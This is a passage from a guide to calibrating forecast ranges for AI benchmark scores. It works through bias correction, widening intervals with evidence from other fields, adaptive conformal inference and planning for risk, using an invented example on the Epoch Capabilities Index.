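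| Several independent outcomes fell near the middle of ranges with the same lead time | Narrow part of the way |
| One scenario gave the reading a much lower chance than the others did | Narrow on that scenario's side |
| Every plausible scenario predicted the same reading | Keep the width |
| The headline measure is on trend, but related measures are not | Keep the width, or widen towards the surprise |
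| The reading shifts weight from the central scenario to the outer ones | Widen |
| The test changed, or the forecasting model turned out to leave something out | Widen until new readings settle the matter |

Several conditions can hold at once. A forecaster with a range to 2030 might narrow the part that depends on the current rate because growth has been steady, keep the part that allows for a later change, and widen the upper end because AI research is speeding up. Each part needs its own number for the calculation, such as a correlation, the size of a possible change, or the probability of the observed progress under each scenario.

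Forecasters should write down the chance of each possible result under each scenario before the next reading arrives. If they wait until progress has come out near the middle, they may lower their weights on a stall and an acceleration only because, in hindsight, it seems that either would have shown up by now. For each scenario, they can also record what progress they would expect in the coming year and the earliest date at which it would look different from the others. If that date is 2029, steady progress in 2027 is no reason to drop the scenario.

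## Setting the width of the next forecast

After scoring past ranges and looking at other fields, a forecaster still has to choose the two ends of the next range. It helps to correct for bias first, then widen the range, then check it against any hard limits, because uncorrected bias inflates the width factor and widening can push the range past a limit.

In an invented example, a forecaster in September 2026 gives a range for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index a year later. The forecaster takes 167 as the best score so far. Epoch AI's score for the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, shifts slightly between editions of the index, and Lee gives 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the forecaster sets the median at 181, with an 80% interval from 173 to 189.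 The standard deviation is 6.2 points (8/1.28).

### From the first draft to the final range

To check for bias, the forecaster collects earlier forecasts made about a year ahead and divides each error by the standard deviation stated at the time. Suppose the scaled errors for five independent outcomes are +1.5, −0.6, +0.9, −1.2 and +0.2. Their average is +0.16, with a standard error of about 0.45, so they show no sign of bias and the forecaster leaves the median at 181.

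If the average had been +1, the forecaster should have looked for the cause. If the starting score was out of date, replacing it with a newer one is enough, and also shifting the median would correct the same error twice. If the forecaster finds no cause, shifting the median by only part of the average error is safer. For a forecaster who thinks biases of about half a standard deviation are typical, the best shift is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.20), or 56%, of the average error, which would move the median up by 3.5 points.

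The root mean square of the five errors is 0.99, so the forecaster's own record gives a width factor of 1.0. But five outcomes are compatible with factors from 0.6 to 2.5, so evidence from other fields still matters. The example uses a factor of 1.9 for those fields, the factor 80% intervals would need if they contained only half the outcomes. The experts in the COVID-19 survey needed a similar factor, about 2.0.

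The forecaster combines the two factors on a logarithmic scale, where "half as wide as it should be" and "twice as wide as it should be" are errors of equal size:

ln k = w × ln(own factor) + (1 − w) × ln(other fields' factor).

With 60% of the weight on the forecaster's own record, k is 1.0^0.6 × 1.9^0.4 = 1.29. The interval then extends 10.3 points on either side of the median instead of 8, so it runs from about 171 to 191.

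The weight should depend on how much evidence the forecaster has. The logarithm of a width factor estimated from n independent outcomes has a variance of roughly 1/(2n). If τ is the standard deviation of one's uncertainty, in logarithms, about whether the other fields' factor applies to AI, then

w = 2n / (2n + 1/τ²).

A τ of 0.39 means the right factor could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower than 1.9. The table uses this τ to show how many outcomes would justify each weight.

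| Weight on own record and other fields | Independent outcomes needed | Width factor | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | about 13 | 1.14 | 172–190 |
| 60% and 40% | about 5 | 1.29 | 171–191 |
| 20% and 80% | about 1 | 1.67 | 168–194 |

The widest of these intervals is almost 50% wider than the narrowest, although all three use the same two factors. The choice of fields also affects the width. Using the finance chiefs' factor of 2.7 with a 40% weight would give a combined factor of 1.49 and an interval from 169 to 193. These numbers depend heavily on judgement, and I would not argue for 1.29 over 1.2 or 1.4.

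Widening this range to allow for measurement error would count that error twice, because the forecaster's past errors came from published scores with similar noise. The change would also be small. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Adding that score's variance to the forecast's would move each end of the range outwards by 0.3 points.

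Changes to the index could matter more. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift when data on other models arrive. An earlier table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3, while Epoch AI's later pages *Claude Opus 4.5* and *GPT-5.2* give 152 and 155. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit those values. The forecast question should state how to convert scores if that happens, because widening the range by any sensible amount would not cover a new scale.

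The forecaster then checks each side of the range separately. The three outcomes above the median give a factor of 1.02 and the two below give 0.95, so there is no reason to treat the sides differently. In another record, outcomes might fall equally often on both sides of the median but lie much further from it on the high side. If the factors were 1.6 above and 1.0 below, the original interval would become 173 to 194, with the median still at 181. Each single-side factor uses only part of the record, so it deserves less weight than a factor for the whole range.

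The last step is to check the range against any hard limits on the score. The index has no maximum, and the low end of 171 is above the best score so far, so the example needs no change. For a percentage score, widening the range in logits keeps it below 100%, but some tests have other limits. According to Epoch AI, some forecasts for RE-Bench in the AI Digest survey exceeded 1.82, the average of the highest possible scores on its seven tasks. Errors in a test can also lower the highest score a model can realistically reach. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, and all the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems, so a forecaster would have needed a good reason to set a 90th percentile of 97% on that test.

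The forecaster should keep a log of the reason for each decision, including decisions to change nothing.

| Check | Evidence | Decision | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Best score 167, growth of 14 points a year | Median 181 | 173–189 |
| Bias | Average error +0.16, standard error 0.45 | Keep the median | 173–189 |
| Own record | Five outcomes, factor 1.0 | Keep the width | 173–189 |
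| Other fields | Factor 1.9, weight 40% | Multiply the width by 1.29 | 171–191 |
| Measurement error | Past errors already include it | Add nothing | 171–191 |
| Separate sides | Factors 1.02 above, 0.95 below | Keep both sides equal | 171–191 |
| Hard limits | No maximum, low end above 167 | Change nothing | 171–191 |

With this log, a scorer can later test whether the borrowed factor helped. If the outcome is 180, the interval score (lower is better) is 16 for the first draft and 20 for the final range. If the outcome is 192, the scores are 46 and 30.

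### When the starting point moves

The starting score in this example soon went out of date. Globaia, a website that charts the index, puts the best score at 174 in November 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast's low end of 171 is already below that. Ten more months at 14 points a year would take the index to about 186. If variance grows in proportion to time, the interval for those ten months is slightly narrower than the original, from about 176 to 195.

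Some of the apparent jump may come from re-estimation, since the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also rose by about 2 points without any new release. It is hard to tell whether the rest marks a faster trend. Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration test that usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but had a 38% rate of false alarms. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. If someone had put the chance of such a doubling at 10%, an alarm would raise their estimate to at most 23% (0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38)).

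The 23% chance of a faster pace should mainly raise the upper end of the range. Combining a 77% chance of 14 points a year with a 23% chance of 28 gives a median of 188 and an interval from 177 to 200, which raises the upper end by 5 points and the lower end by 1. A forecaster whose original range already allowed for a change of pace should raise the upper end by less.

### Automatic adjustment

Software can also adjust the width after every outcome. In conformal prediction, it builds each interval from the percentiles of past errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a version for data whose behaviour may keep changing. Let α be the intended share of misses, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, and let αₜ be the share that the software aims for at forecast number t. After each outcome it sets

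αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the steps.

With γ at 0.1, a miss lowers αₜ from 0.20 to 0.12, so the next range is an 88% interval. A hit raises αₜ from 0.20 to 0.22, which gives a 78% interval. If the forecast distribution is a bell curve, the miss widens the next range by 21% and the hit narrows it by 4%. Four hits cancel one miss, which matches the four hits per miss that 80% intervals should produce.

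Over T forecasts, the share of misses must satisfy

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This holds however the outcomes arise, because αₜ can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Once it falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. Once it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. The upward and downward steps therefore nearly cancel over time, and the share of misses approaches α.

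| Outcomes | Coverage the guarantee allows, for a target of 80% and γ of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% to 100% |
| 20 | 35% to 100% |
| 100 | 71% to 89% |
| 1,000 | 79% to 81% |

A company that forecasts daily sales collects 100 outcomes in just over three months. Someone forecasting AI capabilities, with one independent outcome a year, would need a century, and after ten years the guarantee would still allow any miss rate. Larger steps tighten the limits faster but make the ranges erratic. The next interval would become infinitely wide after a single miss with γ at 0.5, or after three misses in a row with γ at 0.1.

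*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than those of methods that assume more about the data, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of outcomes. All the misses could still fall in years of fast progress. The basic form of the rule also ignores the direction of a miss, so it would widen both ends of a range whose only problem is that it is centred too low.

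Gibbs and Candès also discuss a method by Cauchois and co-authors that doesn't need a long stream of new outcomes. It assumes a limit on how far the future can differ from the past and chooses a more cautious level to match. But it provides no data for estimating that limit, so for AI the limit would be a judgement, much like the weight given to other fields.

### Mistakes and how to spot them

After a biased forecast, the next one needs a different centre rather than a wider range, even though a wider range would have contained the outcome. The usual signs of bias are repeated misses on the same side and a mistaken assumption in the written reasoning. Epoch AI read the explanations that some AI Digest respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts, which were mostly too low. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend, and many expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity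 scores for fear of scrutiny.

The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high, but after the outcome was known, Epoch AI found the arguments behind them broadly right. It concluded that forecasters as a group shouldn't change much in response. A range needs some width for misses like this, where there is no clear error even in hindsight.

It is also a mistake to narrow the range sharply after one good year, and readers can spot this in the log if the latest outcome is the only reason given. If the forecaster in the example gets a sixth outcome exactly at the median, the own-record factor falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and its weight rises to 65%, but the combined factor falls only from about 1.29 to 1.18, which narrows the next range by about 9%. A sixth outcome 2.5 standard deviations from the median would raise the combined factor to 1.53 and widen the range by 19%.

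A five-year range can also be too narrow if the forecaster only scaled up one-year errors. A width of exactly √5 times the one-year width suggests this. That scaling is correct only if yearly surprises are independent and the underlying pace is known and constant. In the September example, it gives a five-year range from 214 to 260 around a median of 237. If growth sped up after the first year by as much as Epoch AI found for April 2024 (90%), the index would reach about 287. If growth slowed by the same factor, the index would end near 211. Both outcomes lie outside the range, although each requires only one change of a size that has already occurred.

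Farmer and Lafond's results for other technologies suggest multiplying the one-year width by 3.7, which gives a range from 199 to 275. This range contains the slower outcome but not the faster one. Anyone forecasting five years ahead should therefore add an allowance for a change of pace and state its size and probability.

Some ranges are so wide that no plausible outcome would fall outside them. A range from 167 to 230 for the September question would cover everything from no progress to growth 4.5 times as fast as the recent trend. If a forecaster calls this an 80% interval but can't describe a believable year that would put the result outside it, the label is wrong. One test is to let the forecaster choose between winning a prize if the outcome falls inside the range and entering a lottery with an 80% chance of winning the same prize. Someone who clearly prefers to bet on the range believes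 its probability is above 80% and should narrow it or state a higher probability.

### Putting caution into the decision

If being caught unprepared would do serious harm, that is a reason to prepare for a higher percentile of the forecast. It isn't a reason to widen the range, as people sometimes do, because the harm doesn't change the probability of any outcome.

Suppose a bank is protecting its software against attacks that use AI. Protection against systems one index point stronger costs $1 million, and each point by which the best system exceeds the bank's preparations causes $10 million of damage. The bank should add protection until the chance of needing another point falls to 10%, because the cost of that point then equals the damage it is expected to prevent. It should therefore prepare for the forecast's 90th percentile, which is 191. In general, the chance of exceeding the chosen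 level should equal the cost of one more point of protection divided by the damage that point would prevent if it were needed.

| Damage per unprotected point | Percentile to prepare for | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50th | 181 |
| $4 million | 75th | 186 |
| $10 million | 90th | 191 |
| $50 million | 98th | 198 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, preparing for a score of 191 instead of 181 means planning for systems that can complete tasks about four times as long.

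The last row depends on the shape of the tail as well as the 80% interval. With the same interval but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the 98th percentile is 203 instead of 198. Anyone with that much at stake should ask the forecaster for the 98th percentile directly.

Suppose the forecaster widens the range by another 50% to be safe, and the bank still prepares for the 90th percentile. The bank would prepare for 196.5 instead of 191.3, spending an extra $5.2 million. If the original range was accurate, the extra spending would prevent only $3 million of expected damage, so the bank would be $2.2 million worse off on average.

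The padded range would also mislead people with different risks. A software company whose new product needs a certain level of AI capability would lose money if progress were slow, so it might plan around the 10th percentile. That is 171 in the honest range but about 165 in the padded one, which is below the best score at the time of the forecast.
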